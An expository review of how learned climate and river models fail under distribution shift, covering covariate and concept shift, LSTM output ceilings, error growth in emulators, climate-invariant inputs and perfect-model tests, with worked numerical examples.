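# How Learned Models Fail When the World Drifts Away from Their Training Data: Evidence from Climate and River Models, and from AI Systems That Change Their Surroundings

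## What a trained model assumes about the future

A trained model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer sets so that the function's outputs match a record of past cases. Anyone who applies the model to later cases assumes that the record covered the new conditions and that the same inputs still lead to the same outcomes. Climate science and hydrology (the study of water on land) are good fields for testing these assumptions because the climate is moving away from the conditions of the decades on record, and scientists have measured weather and rivers throughout the change. The assumptions also matter for AI systems whose use changes the conditions they operate in.

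Suppose engineers fit a river model to daily weather and flow from 1960 to 1990 and use it to size a reservoir for 2060. They feed it rainfall and temperature from a climate projection, and it returns a flow for each day of 2060. Those flows look just like the ones for 1975, but nobody can check them against the river for more than thirty years. In *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions*, Bohl, Wood and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this exercise that can be checked. They fitted models to 1960–1990 data from 918 catchments (areas of land that each drain to one point on a river) in Central Europe and scored them on 2000–2023, when the median catchment was 1.4 °C warmer.

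### The models and what they compute

HBV, the process-based model in that test, dates from the 1970s. It treats a catchment as a set of connected stores for snow, soil moisture and groundwater, and calculates daily river flow from daily weather while keeping the water in the stores in balance. Hydrologists fit its 14 parameters to one catchment at a time, and have long used such models to study the effects of climate change. To calculate snowmelt, for example, the model multiplies a fitted factor by the number of degrees above a melting threshold. With a factor of 3 millimetres per degree, a day 4 degrees above the threshold melts 12 millimetres of water and a day 8 degrees above it melts 24, even if the record contains no day that warm. The model uses the same equation in a warmer climate, but with a factor fitted to the old climate.

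A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is the standard learned model of river flow. It predicts daily flow from daily weather and fixed facts about the catchment, such as its terrain and soils. It carries internal numbers from day to day, so snow that fell in January can affect the output for May. It has no equations for melting or evaporation, and nothing forces it to conserve water. One LSTM is usually used for hundreds of catchments, and hydrologists value it most for rivers without gauges.

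Bohl and colleagues tested a hybrid model in which an LSTM predicts HBV's parameters from the weather and catchment characteristics. Sixteen parallel copies of HBV then turn the weather into flow. Two of the parameters change daily, while the others stay fixed through each test period. The hybrid is meant to combine the LSTM's accuracy on ungauged rivers with HBV's water balance for use in climate impact studies.

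*How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?* (Schmidt, Benson and colleagues, 2026) describes climate emulators, by contrast, as models that reproduce a physical climate model by learning statistical relationships from data, either from its simulations or from observations. The observations usually come as a reanalysis, a gridded reconstruction of past weather that combines measurements with a weather model. ACE, a much-studied emulator developed at the Allen Institute for AI, takes in the state of the global atmosphere on a grid of about one degree, along with outside conditions such as sea-surface temperature and sunlight, and predicts the atmosphere six hours later. That output becomes the next input, so one simulated year takes 1,460 steps. Its successor, ACE2, runs about 130 times faster than the physics-based model it reproduces, according to the review *Artificial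 Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026). That speed would let researchers run very large sets of simulations, but of 60 papers that cited ACE2 by June 2026, Schmidt and colleagues found only two that used it in a practical application. Other emulators predict yearly climate directly from emissions, without simulating weather.

A learned component, or parameterisation, replaces only one part of a physics-based climate model. Clouds and turbulence are too small for the model's grid, so a trained function predicts the heating and moistening they cause from the temperature, humidity and other conditions in a column of air. Ordinary physics code calculates how the air moves. This combination is also a hybrid model, and modellers use it for the same projections as a conventional climate model.

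### How hydrologists score a river model

The usual score is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which compares a model's squared errors with those of a constant guess at the observed mean:

NSE = 1 − Σ(simulated − observed)² / Σ(observed − observed mean)²

Here are five invented days with a mean observed flow of 30 cubic metres per second.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
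| Observed flow | 10 | 20 | 60 | 30 | 30 | |
| Simulated flow | 12 | 18 | 50 | 34 | 26 | |
| Squared error | 4 | 4 | 100 | 16 | 16 | 140 |
| Squared distance from the mean | 400 | 100 | 900 | 0 | 0 | 1,400 |

The NSE is 1 − 140/1,400 = 0.90. A perfect simulation would score 1, and a model that gave 30 every day would score 0. Most of the error comes from the high flow on day 3. This is typical, because squaring the errors gives floods a heavy weight.

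The score also depends on how much the river's flow varies. If the observed flows had been 20, 25, 45, 30 and 30 and the model had missed each by the same amount as before, the second sum would be 350 and the NSE would drop to 0.60. So the NSE can be lower in a later period because the model got worse or only because the flow varied less.

### Training and deployment distributions

Write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome. The training distribution gives the probability of each combination of X and Y under the conditions that produced the record, here Central European weather and flow from 1960 to 1990. The deployment distribution gives the same probabilities for the conditions in which people use the model, here 2060. For a model h and a loss ℓ, which measures how bad an error is, there are two expected errors:

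training error = E_train[ℓ(Y, h(X))]

deployment error = E_deploy[ℓ(Y, h(X))]

E is the average over the distribution. Fitting lowers the training error, but the engineers care about the deployment error, and they have no sample from 2060 to estimate it from.

The two distributions can differ in two ways, because any joint distribution splits into P(X), how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X), which outputs tend to follow from it. Covariate shift is a change in P(X) alone, and concept shift is a change in P(Y|X). Textbook definitions of concept shift, like the one for time series in *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026), also require P(X) to stay the same, but both can easily change at once in a warming catchment.

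The seasons are an everyday example of covariate shift. If a model is fitted to northern winters and applied to summers, its inputs describe warmer, moister air, but the physics that determines how the air changes is the same in both seasons. *No Epoch Like the Present* (Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) also treats climate change as a covariate shift, one that is growing and already visible in atmospheric data since 1979.

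Researchers have measured a concept shift in southern Australia. In *Comparing drivers of hydrological shifts across regions*, Campion, Fowler and colleagues (2026) used a statistical method to infer from yearly data whether a river had switched to a different relation between rainfall and runoff. After a run of dry years, 129 of 254 eastern catchments (51%) and 34 of 54 western ones (63%) yielded less runoff than before for the same rainfall. By the end of the records, 45 of the eastern catchments had recovered, but only 3 of the western ones had. The causes are still disputed. In *Explaining changes in rainfall–runoff relationships during and after Australia's Millennium Drought*, Fowler, Peel and colleagues (2022) assessed 24 explanations for the south-east and judged only three plausible without reservation. They put most weight on the unprecedented length of the drought together with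 falling groundwater.

The relation between rain and runoff can change even if physical laws do not, because a model's inputs may leave out part of the physical state. A model that takes in only rainfall leaves out the water table, and when the water table drops, the same rain produces a different flow. Adding groundwater to the inputs might turn much of this concept shift into covariate shift. The claim that climate change leaves the underlying relation intact is therefore safest for a model whose inputs describe the full physical state, and few models have such inputs.

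The Australian rivers also show that silent failure, a large error that neither the model's output nor its stated uncertainty reveals, is not limited to neural networks. Water managers there commonly explore future scenarios with simple process-based models, and Campion and colleagues note that many of these overestimate runoff once the relation between rainfall and runoff has shifted. The overestimate looks like an ordinary flow for that much rain. An error margin calculated from the years before the drought would also reflect the old relation, so it would not reveal the error.

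### Three ways of leaving the training data

The simplest way is a value beyond the range of the record, such as a summer day hotter than any between 1960 and 1990.

Inputs can also form a new combination while each stays within its old range. Greenhouse gases and temperature have risen together in the observed record. If people cooled the planet artificially while carbon dioxide stayed high, the record might contain each value but not the two together. Beucler and colleagues warn that a purely data-driven model could fail in this case, because the record never separated the two effects.

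Checking inputs one at a time misses new combinations. Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber (2014), in *Here be dragons*, built a tool to find them, using the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the average of the data after allowing for spread and correlation. For two standardised inputs x and y with correlation r, its square is

d² = (x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose two inputs have a correlation of r = 0.9. A point with both inputs 1.5 standard deviations above average has a Mahalanobis distance d of about 1.5. If one input is instead 1.5 standard deviations below average, d rises to about 6.7, though neither value is unusual on its own. Mesgaran and colleagues tried a tool that uses this distance on a model of where an Australian shrub could grow around the world. Of 10,785 places where every climate variable lay within the range of the reference data, 6,617 (61%)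 had combinations of values that didn't fit the correlations in that data.

Both of these cases are extrapolation, which means predicting for inputs, or combinations of inputs, that the training data did not cover. A change in the relation between inputs and outcome is a separate problem, and it can occur even when the inputs are ordinary. In many Australian catchments, for example, a year of average rainfall now yields less water than it used to. Checking the inputs alone will not reveal such a change, so someone has to measure the outcome.

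The cases are harder to separate where the training data have gaps. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift fails there. It compares the old and new P(Y|X) at the same input, but if the old data never came near that input, the old P(Y|X) could be anything. For example, a record with no 42 °C days can't be used to determine whether the river's response to such days has changed. Chen and Xia instead pair old inputs with new ones, keeping the two inputs in a pair close on average, and compare the outcomes within each pair. This gives a definite number that can be estimated from data, but it doesn't measure concept shift alone, because the outcomes in a pair may differ simply because the inputs do.

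### Shifts that the model itself causes

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) distinguishes exogenous shifts, which would happen without the model, from endogenous shifts, which result from decisions people base on its output. Both can affect a flood forecast. Warming causes an exogenous shift because it changes the river whatever the forecaster does.

Suppose the model forecasts a peak of 900 cubic metres per second at a town. The operator of a reservoir upstream releases water early to make room, catches part of the flood, and the peak reaches only 600. The forecast helped reduce the flood, but in the archive it appears to be wrong by 300. If the developers refit the model to that archive without recording the release, it will learn to predict a peak of 600 for such storms. The operator may then see no reason to release water before the next one, and the peak will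 reach 900. This is an endogenous concept shift, in which the same storm leads to a different flow because somebody used the forecast.

Fybish and Susnjak call a prediction self-negating when the response to it prevents the predicted outcome. A prediction can also be self-fulfilling, as when a bank's model rates a borrower as risky, the bank charges more interest, and the extra cost pushes the borrower into default. Mathematical treatments of endogenous shift make the distribution of the data depend on the model in use. Most river studies deliberately exclude this kind of shift. Bohl and colleagues, for instance, left out catchments whose reservoirs could hold 10% or more of a year's flow, so their results are almost entirely about exogenous shift.

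### The end of the stationary climate

Water engineers used to assume stationarity, meaning that rivers vary within fixed limits, so a long enough gauge record gives the odds of future floods. Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008) argued in *Stationarity is dead* that human-caused climate change had made this assumption unsafe as a default. The stakes were high because, by their account, the world was spending more than half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure.

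Matalas (2012), in *Comment on the Announced Death of Stationarity*, called the announcement premature because almost any description of a changing series still has a stationary part. Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015), in *On Critiques of 'Stationarity is Dead'*, largely accepted his mathematical point. Annual flow can be written as Z = a + bz, where z is stationary noise and a and b change over time, but their claim concerned Z, the flow that a reservoir has to handle. They also agreed that river records alone can hardly settle whether stationarity holds, since slow natural swings look much like trends, so they based their argument on the physics of a warming atmosphere. They did not think anyone had yet found a replacement for the assumption of stationarity.

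Trained models look like a candidate because they need less than stationarity. The weather may change as long as the fitted relation holds and extends to the new weather. Several kinds of evidence bear on whether it does:

- Theory can establish what a good fit to old data guarantees, and under which assumptions. It cannot tell whether a particular river meets them.
- In a perfect-model test a simulation stands in for the future, so researchers know the right answer even for a much warmer world. As Beucler and colleagues point out, success shows agreement with the simulation, which may itself be wrong about the Earth.
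- A perturbation test changes one input, for instance by adding 3 °C to every day, and checks whether the output responds as physics requires. No gauge ever measured the altered river, so the verdict is only as good as the physics behind it.
- The historical record has real outcomes, but only modest warming so far, and a single course of events in which the causes of warming changed together.
- Forecasts of record-breaking weather face real events outside the training range. They run for days or weeks, which leaves the slow response of the climate untested.

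Studying endogenous shift needs experiments and field data on systems in use, because data collected before a model's release cannot include people's reactions to it.

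## Why a good fit to past data does not secure the future

Theory needs no data from a warmer world, so it can be applied before any test. The standard result about fitting is that if a model is not too flexible for the amount of data, and later cases come from the same distribution as the record, its error on the later cases will probably be close to its error on the record. Under covariate shift the second condition fails, and the deployment error becomes a reweighted version of the training error:

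E_deploy[ℓ(Y, h(X))] = E_train[(P_deploy(X) / P_train(X)) · ℓ(Y, h(X))]

Suppose 1% of the days in a record are hot, and a model's squared error averages 1 on ordinary days and 20 on hot ones. The training error is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 20 = 1.19. If 10% of days are hot in 2060, the deployment error is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9. Engineers with a good climate projection could calculate this today. But the formula divides by P_train(X), so it is undefined for a kind of day that never occurred in the record, and it no longer holds if P(Y|X) changes. At least four mechanisms can produce large errors in these two cases.

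### Inputs that moved together in the past

Suppose that evaporation equals solar radiation R, in suitable units, and that temperature T has no effect on it. In the training record T always equalled R, because sunny days were warm. A modeller fits

predicted evaporation = w_R·R + w_T·T

The prediction on this record is (w_R + w_T)·R, so every pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits perfectly. If T then rises by 1 while R stays fixed, true evaporation stays the same, but the model's prediction changes by w_T, which could be any number.

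| w_R | w_T | Error on the record | Predicted change when T rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The training method determines which pair of weights the modeller gets. Gradient descent, the usual method for neural networks, repeatedly moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error. If R has a mean square of 1, half the mean squared error is ½(1 − w_R − w_T)². Its slope with respect to each weight is −(1 − w_R − w_T), so both weights receive the same correction at every step. With a step size of 0.25 and a start at zero, each weight goes to 0.25, then 0.375, then 0.4375, and approaches 0.5. The trained model therefore predicts 0.5 units of extra evaporation for a warming that causes none.

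The value 0.5 has no physical meaning. If the modeller had recorded temperature in a unit half as large, so that every value doubled, gradient descent from zero would have given an effect of 0.8 for the same warming. Random starting weights would give other values.

Real inputs are never perfectly correlated, so a model trained for long enough on enough clean data would reach the right weights, though this can take a long time. If R and T have a correlation of 0.99, gradient descent corrects an error in the sum of the weights about 200 times as strongly as an error in their difference. With a step size of 0.5, the weights after 100 steps are about 0.70 for radiation and 0.30 for temperature, and this model has an NSE of 0.998 on the record. The argument therefore requires that the inputs were too closely correlated for the available data and training to separate them, and that their relationship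 changes later. If radiation and temperature keep rising together exactly as before, every model in the table remains correct.

In *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, Wi and Steinschneider (2024) trace an LSTM river model's unrealistic water losses under warming to the past correlation between temperature and the atmosphere's demand for water. Atmosphere emulators had a similar problem because two of their inputs, sea temperature and carbon dioxide, were correlated. Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) corrected it in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* by adding simulations that varied the two independently.

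An easier remedy is to hide some inputs during training. Carbon dioxide rises every year, so an emulator can use it to track the date instead of learning its physical effect. Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE*, hid a random selection of up to 20 inputs at each training step to make the emulator less dependent on any single one. In the evaporation example, though, hiding R and T equally often would only spread the weight evenly between them. The modeller can find out that radiation alone matters only from data in which the two differ or from knowledge of the physics.

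### Outputs with a ceiling

An LSTM calculates each day's flow from a list of hidden values. Each hidden value is a product of two factors:

h = o · tanh(c)

Here c is the cell state, the network's memory. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, and the output gate o lies between 0 and 1, so h also lies between −1 and 1. The usual river model then converts the hidden values into flow with a linear layer:

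predicted flow = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

No term can be larger than the absolute value of its weight. The prediction therefore cannot exceed b + Σ|wᵢ|, as Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024) showed in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*.

If a network has three hidden values, weights of 2, −1.5 and 0.5, and b = 0.3, its output approaches a maximum of 0.3 + 2 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 4.3 as the hidden values approach 1, −1 and 1. Modellers usually standardise flows before training, and hydrologists often divide flow by catchment area, which gives it the same unit as rain. If the mean flow was 2 millimetres a day and the standard deviation 5, the ceiling is 2 + 5 × 4.3 = 23.5 millimetres a day. The weights stay fixed after training, so no amount of rain can raise the output above that.

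Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, calculated the ceiling for LSTMs they had trained on 196 Swiss catchments. They then replaced the rain on very wet days with estimates of the storms expected once in 50, 100 or 300 years. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, calculated the ceiling for an LSTM trained on 531 US catchments. As a stress test, they had removed every year with a flow above the five-year flood from the training data, which made the ceiling more restrictive than it would be in practice. All flows in the table are in millimetres a day.

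| Model | Hidden values | Ceiling | Highest output in tests | Largest flow in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baste and colleagues, Switzerland | 64 | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| Baste and colleagues, Switzerland | 256 | 120 | 75 | 183 |
| Baste and colleagues, Switzerland and US | 256 | 194 | 110 | 299 |
| Acuña Espinoza and colleagues, US without large floods | 128 | 83.9 | 78.9 | – |

The Swiss models could not predict flows as high as some of the floods in their training data. The record contained 66 days with flows above 73 millimetres, but these made up only about 0.01% of it. The smallest network still reached a median NSE of 0.84 in the test period. A model can therefore score well on average but fit the largest floods poorly, even when they are within its training range.

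The output also levelled off well below the ceiling. Baste and colleagues fed the smallest network 1,000 millimetres of rain a day for several days, and it still produced no more than 60. The cause lies in how the network updates its memory:

new c = f · old c + i · g

The forget gate f sets how much memory to keep, and the input gate i sets how much of the new signal g to add. In most one-day storms, the input gate kept the extreme rain out of the memory or the forget gate discarded much of what was already there. In the three catchments with the strongest response, the 300-year storm had 39% more rain than the 50-year storm, but the LSTM predicted only 6% more flow. Hydrologists expect the share of rain that runs off to stay the same or increase in bigger storms, because the ground fills with water.

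The hybrid model in the same experiment raised its flow by 51%. It has no such ceiling because its flow comes from HBV's stores, which can hold any amount of water. Its floods could still be too low, because its response was nearly linear, which may be too weak if saturated ground sheds a growing share of the rain. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues found that process-based and hybrid models also underestimated the largest floods, for other reasons.

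Attempts to raise or remove the limit have had mixed results. Baste and colleagues added a penalty for the largest error to the training objective. This raised the limit to about 101 millimetres, but the highest outputs did not rise to match, and the median NSE fell to 0.75. When they replaced tanh with an unbounded function, training became unstable.

How often the ceiling matters depends on the training data. Kratzert and colleagues trained one LSTM on 531 US catchments and found only 10 daily flows above its ceiling in a ten-year test period. When they trained a separate LSTM for each catchment, more than 6,000 flows exceeded their models' ceilings. The levelling-off may matter more often than the ceiling itself. In *HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of physics tests for river models, a publicly released flood-forecasting LSTM turned only 7% of added extreme rain into runoff,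 compared with at least 56% in a reference model that conserves water exactly. Part of the shortfall may come from the test itself, which used an invented catchment and some approximated inputs. *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation beyond the limits of traditional and data-driven models* (Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues, 2026) also cites saturation inside the network as one explanation for LSTMs' larger errors on rare flood peaks.

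### Thin coverage of combinations

Li and colleagues calculate how few combinations of inputs even a long record can contain, using six variables that describe the weather and the state of a catchment. Divide each into 10 bins, and there are 10⁶, or one million, possible combinations. Forty years of daily data contain 14,610 days, and each day belongs to one combination, so the record can cover at most

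14,610 / 1,000,000 ≈ 1.5%

The real share is smaller because similar days recur. An LSTM has far more than six inputs. The Swiss LSTM used five weather variables on each of 365 days, or 1,825 numbers, plus facts about the catchment.

However, this percentage depends heavily on how finely each variable is binned. With five bins per variable there are only 15,625 combinations, and the same record could in principle cover 94% of them. Many combinations are also physically impossible or nearly so, such as a deep snowpack after a month of 30 °C days, so the training data doesn't have to include them.

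A smooth relation can be learned with much less coverage. If flow were a linear function of the six variables, error-free measurements from seven well-chosen days would determine it everywhere. Thin coverage is a problem when the relation has thresholds or interactions that the covered combinations do not reveal. For example, heavy rain and frozen soil may each be common in a record but rarely occur together, so a model trained on that record has little basis for predicting the flood that follows when the water can't soak in.

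A model can also score well inside the covered range with the wrong mechanism. Li and colleagues fitted two simple process-based models to the same synthetic flow record. The one that conserved water had an NSE of 0.97. The other lost 15% of its water to a sink that did not appear in its outputs, yet its NSE was 0.93, well above the 0.75 that a common guideline sets as the threshold for "very good".

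### Models that run on their own output

When an emulator such as ACE runs on its own output, it also takes in its own errors. Let e be the error in some quantity, such as temperature. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by a factor a and adds a small new error ε. After n steps from a perfect start, the error is

e_n = ε(aⁿ − 1) / (a − 1), or nε if a = 1

A new error of 0.001 °C per step would be hard to notice in a test of single steps. Its effect over a long simulation depends on a, the factor by which each step multiplies the existing error. If a = 0.9, old errors fade and the total settles at 0.01 °C. If a = 1, the total reaches 1.46 °C after a simulated year of 1,460 steps. If a = 1.01, the total passes 1 °C after about 240 steps, or 60 simulated days.

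The formula treats ε as constant, which can understate the error. Training keeps ε small for states in the training data. Once accumulated error moves the model into a state outside that data, the next step may add a larger error and move it further away.

Growing errors do not always spoil a climate simulation. The atmosphere is chaotic, so even a perfect weather model cannot predict individual storms for long if its starting point is slightly wrong, but it can still produce the right number of storms over thirty years. Growing errors are a danger in slowly changing quantities, such as the average temperature or the water stored underground, when nothing pulls them back toward the right value. In many emulator runs, the modellers prescribe the sea-surface temperature, which constrains the air above the sea and in effect keeps a below 1 for some errors. A run in which the ocean also responds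 is less constrained.

Modellers can also train an emulator on its own output. Clark and colleagues trained theirs first on single steps, then on runs of 1 to 20 steps, or up to five days. Yermakov and colleagues used a similar two-stage procedure and tested their emulators in runs of 46 years, or about 67,000 steps. They found that hiding inputs during training increased the single-step error but reduced the error in five-year runs, so single-step accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy in long runs.

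A river LSTM is less exposed to this problem. It usually takes weather data as input rather than its own past flows, and the Swiss version calculated each day's flow from the latest 365 days, so an error in its memory could not build up for longer than that. Models with permanent water stores have no such limit. Li and colleagues warn that a small imbalance at each step can build up in the stores without showing in the streamflow. For instance, a gain of 0.1 millimetres of water a day adds 365 millimetres in ten years.

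### When today's data can stand in for the future

The strongest reason for optimism is that the Earth already has many climates. A catchment with an average temperature of 6 °C may warm to 9 °C, far outside its own record, but other catchments are that warm today. Wi and Steinschneider describe how a model trained on both kinds of catchment could learn the response to warmth from the warmer one and apply it to the cooler one. Kratzert and colleagues argue similarly that a record storm is less likely to be an extrapolation if the training data include a very humid catchment from elsewhere. Researchers often miss this benefit by training models on individual catchments, as they did in 122 of the 150 papers on LSTM river models that Kratzert and colleagues surveyed.

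Substituting space for time in this way works if two places with the same inputs respond in the same way. In the notation of covariate shift, P(Y|X) has to be the same in the warm region today as in the cool region later, so X must include every relevant difference between them. Soils and vegetation make this difficult. A region that has been warm for thousands of years has plants suited to warmth, but a cool region that warms within decades may keep much of its old forest for a while.

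The fixed facts about each catchment, which often include its average climate, cause a related problem. An LSTM can use them to distinguish warm catchments from cool ones. When Li and colleagues raised the daily temperatures in their test of the released LSTM, runoff fell only slightly, but it fell more when they also updated the fixed climate facts to match. Part of what the model had learned about climate therefore depended on inputs that a user might leave unchanged in a projection for 2060.

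Data from more places also don't help if the same inputs move together in all of them. In the evaporation example, a second region that is both warmer and sunnier adds more points with T = R, and every pair of weights that adds up to 1 still fits. A region with R = 1 and T = 2 would determine the weights. Evaporation there is 1, so w_R + 2w_T = 1, and together with w_R + w_T = 1 this gives w_T = 0. Wi and Steinschneider found that temperature and evaporative demand are correlated across regions as well as over time, and that even an LSTM trained on 531 catchments responded unrealistically to warming. Bohl and colleagues report that researchers disagree on how much additional catchments help, with Wi and Steinschneider finding more realistic responses to warming and Reichert and colleagues finding no improvement. Some future conditions have no counterpart anywhere today. Carbon dioxide mixes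 through the whole atmosphere, so no region can supply data collected at the concentration of 2060.

A second reason for optimism is that some relations hardly change with the climate if the modeller describes them in the right variables. *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (Beucler, Gentine and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to learned components. One usual input is specific humidity, the mass of water vapour in a kilogram of air. Near sea level, air can hold about 14.5 grams per kilogram at 20 °C and about 18.5 at 24 °C. If a training climate never gets warmer than 20 °C, a value of 16.7 is outside its range. Relative humidity is the vapour present divided by the most that the air can hold, so air at 24 °C with 16.7 grams per kilogram has a relative humidity of about 90%, which is ordinary in both climates.

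The change of variable brings inputs from the warmer climate into the range the model was trained on, without requiring any data from that climate. It helps only if clouds and storms respond to relative humidity in much the same way in both climates. The reason to expect this has to come from physics, because data from a single climate cannot establish it. Beucler and colleagues note that exact invariance is hard to find in practice, so they look for relations that stay approximately constant.

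### How large the error can be

To limit the size of an error outside the training data, theory needs an assumption about how fast things can change. Suppose that neither the true outcome nor the prediction changes by more than L for each unit of distance between inputs. If the model has an error of e at the nearest training case, its error at a distance d from that case is at most

e + 2Ld

With e = 1 millimetre, L = 5 millimetres per degree and d = 3 degrees, the limit is 31 millimetres. The actual error could be anything from 0 to 31 millimetres. The modeller can study L for the fitted model, but cannot determine from the record what L is for a river that may cross a threshold in conditions nobody has measured.

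How a model behaves beyond its training data depends partly on its type. A linear regression continues its line, while a random forest, which averages the outcomes of similar training cases, stays near the values at the edge of its data. If the true outcome rises by 2 units per degree and the data end at 30 °C, a linear model with the right slope is still correct at 34 °C, but the forest's prediction is about 8 units too low. Neural networks are harder to predict. Beucler, Gentine and colleagues trained networks on the same data in different ways and got very different predictions outside the training range.

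## Simulation tests of learned components inside climate models

In a perfect-model test of a learned component, climate modellers run a detailed cloud simulation twice, once over a cool sea and once over a warmer one. They train a network on the cool run alone to predict how clouds heat and moisten each column of air, then give it columns from the warm run and compare its predictions with the simulation's results. They can also train a second network on the warm run to measure how much error remains even with training data from the warmer climate.

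In *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, Beucler and colleagues applied this design to a simulated planet covered by ocean, with a small cloud model inside each grid cell. Compared with a reference climate, the sea was 4 °C colder in the training run and 4 °C warmer in the test run. The learned model's inputs were the temperature and specific humidity at each height, surface pressure, sunlight and the heat rising from the surface. The table gives mean squared errors over the whole planet, in W²/m⁴.

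| Model | Training climate | Error in the cold climate | Error in the warm climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, original inputs | Cold | 288 | 759 |
| Neural network, original inputs | Cold | 172 | 2,167 |
| Neural network, rewritten inputs | Cold | 169 | 422 |
| Neural network, original inputs | Warm | 386 | 362 |

With the original inputs, the cold-trained network had 40% less error than the linear regression in the cold climate but almost three times as much in the warm one. The worst errors were in the tropics, where the warm run had surface temperatures that occurred nowhere in the cold run. Further training on the cold run increased the network's error in the warm climate.

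### Rewriting the inputs

Beucler and colleagues then rewrote three inputs so that their ranges would change little with warming. Replacing specific humidity with relative humidity cut the error in the warm tropics by a factor of 5 to 10. They also divided the latent heat flux, the energy that evaporation carries up from the surface, by a measure of how far the air near the surface is from saturation. They replaced temperature with the buoyancy of an imaginary parcel of air rising from the surface.

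The buoyancy calculation starts from the energy of a kilogram of moist air:

h = Lq + cT + gz

Here Lq is the heat that the water vapour would release by condensing, cT is the heat of the air itself (with T in kelvin), and gz is the energy due to height. A rising parcel that doesn't mix with its surroundings keeps the same h, so its value near the surface, h_parcel, still applies higher up. The next step is to calculate h_sat, the energy that the surrounding air at a given height would have if it were saturated. If h_parcel is larger, the parcel is warmer than its surroundings by about

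ΔT = (h_parcel − h_sat) / (κc)

The factor κ is greater than 1 because a warmer parcel also holds more vapour, which takes up part of the extra energy. The buoyancy is g·ΔT/T. The following invented example uses roughly tropical values at a height of about 5.9 kilometres.

| | Cooler climate | Warmer climate |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature near the surface | 27 °C | 31 °C |
| Vapour near the surface | 17.0 g/kg | 21.4 g/kg |
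| h_parcel | 343.7 kJ/kg | 358.7 kJ/kg |
| Temperature at 5.9 km | −5 °C | 1 °C |
| h_sat at 5.9 km | 339.7 kJ/kg | 353.9 kJ/kg |
| κ | 1.98 | 2.46 |
| ΔT | 2.0 °C | 1.9 °C |

The air at this height warmed by 6 °C, which could easily push the original input outside its training range. How much warmer the parcel was than the surrounding air hardly changed, so a network that uses buoyancy as an input gets nearly the same value in both climates.

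With all three inputs rewritten, the error in the warm tropics was within about 25% of the error of a network trained in the warm climate, and the global gap was 17%.

This success depended partly on data from a second climate. Physics suggested the candidate formulas, but Beucler and colleagues ranked them by how well networks trained on the coldest run performed in the reference run, which was 4 °C warmer. Modellers with observations of only one climate could not have made that comparison. They could also have rejected a useful formula, because rewriting temperature seemed harmful until the team also rewrote humidity.

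Rewriting the inputs also didn't help with every kind of change. Beucler and colleagues trained another network on a cold planet with continents and tested it on the cold ocean planet. Rewriting the inputs raised its error from 247 to 312. Adding two standard methods against overfitting then lowered the error to 229.

### Learning the rewriting from data

Deriving such formulas by hand takes expert knowledge and a lot of trial and error. Liu and O'Gorman (2025), in *CERA*, trained a network to learn its own. An encoder turns the temperature and water content at each of 30 heights into three new numbers. A decoder is trained to reconstruct the inputs from these numbers, which discourages the encoder from discarding information. For two of the three numbers, the training objective also penalises any difference between their distributions in the two climates. The network that predicts the effects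 of clouds receives only those two.

The penalty is the earth mover's distance. For one variable and two samples of equal size, it is the average gap between matching values once both samples are sorted. If the variable takes the values 1, 2 and 4 in the cooler climate and 2, 5 and 6 in the warmer one, the gaps are 1, 3 and 2, and the distance is 2. An encoder could reduce the distance to zero by giving every column of air the same number, so Liu and O'Gorman chose the strongest penalty that still left enough spread in the encoder's output.

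They trained the predictor on outcomes from the cooler climate only, and used just the inputs from the climate 4 °C warmer. The method therefore needs an estimate of what the warmer air will be like, perhaps from an ordinary climate model, but not a detailed simulation of its clouds. The scores below are R² averaged over five outputs. R² has the same formula as the NSE.

| Inputs to the predictor | Cooler climate | 4 °C warmer |
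|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Relative humidity and buoyancy | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| CERA | 0.75 | 0.53 |

CERA lost its lead over the hand-derived formulas when Liu and O'Gorman added radiative heating to the outputs, as Beucler and colleagues had done. The two methods then did about equally well in the warmer climate. CERA's results also varied more from one random start to the next.

All three networks predicted rainfall incorrectly in the warmer climate. The network with the original inputs predicted far too many downpours of more than 200 millimetres a day. The network with relative humidity and buoyancy as inputs predicted too little rain at almost every intensity. CERA closely matched the frequency of the heaviest rain, above 300 millimetres a day, but predicted too few events between 40 and 300 millimetres. It also lost accuracy in the lowest layer of tropical air.

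As with relative humidity, matching the distributions helps only if the transformed inputs relate to cloud behavior in the same way in both climates. CERA cannot check this because it receives no outcomes from the warmer climate. Liu and O'Gorman acknowledge that some processes may have no climate-invariant form.

### Running the network inside a climate model

In all these tests, the detailed simulation supplied every input. Inside a climate model, the network's output affects its own input at the next step, so errors can accumulate. Lin, Bhouri and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-testing the coupled behavior of hybrid physics-machine learning climate simulations*, tested this on a simulated ocean planet. They trained 330 networks for each of four sets of inputs, then ran them inside the climate model over a sea 4 °C warmer than in training. Most runs crashed within one simulated year.

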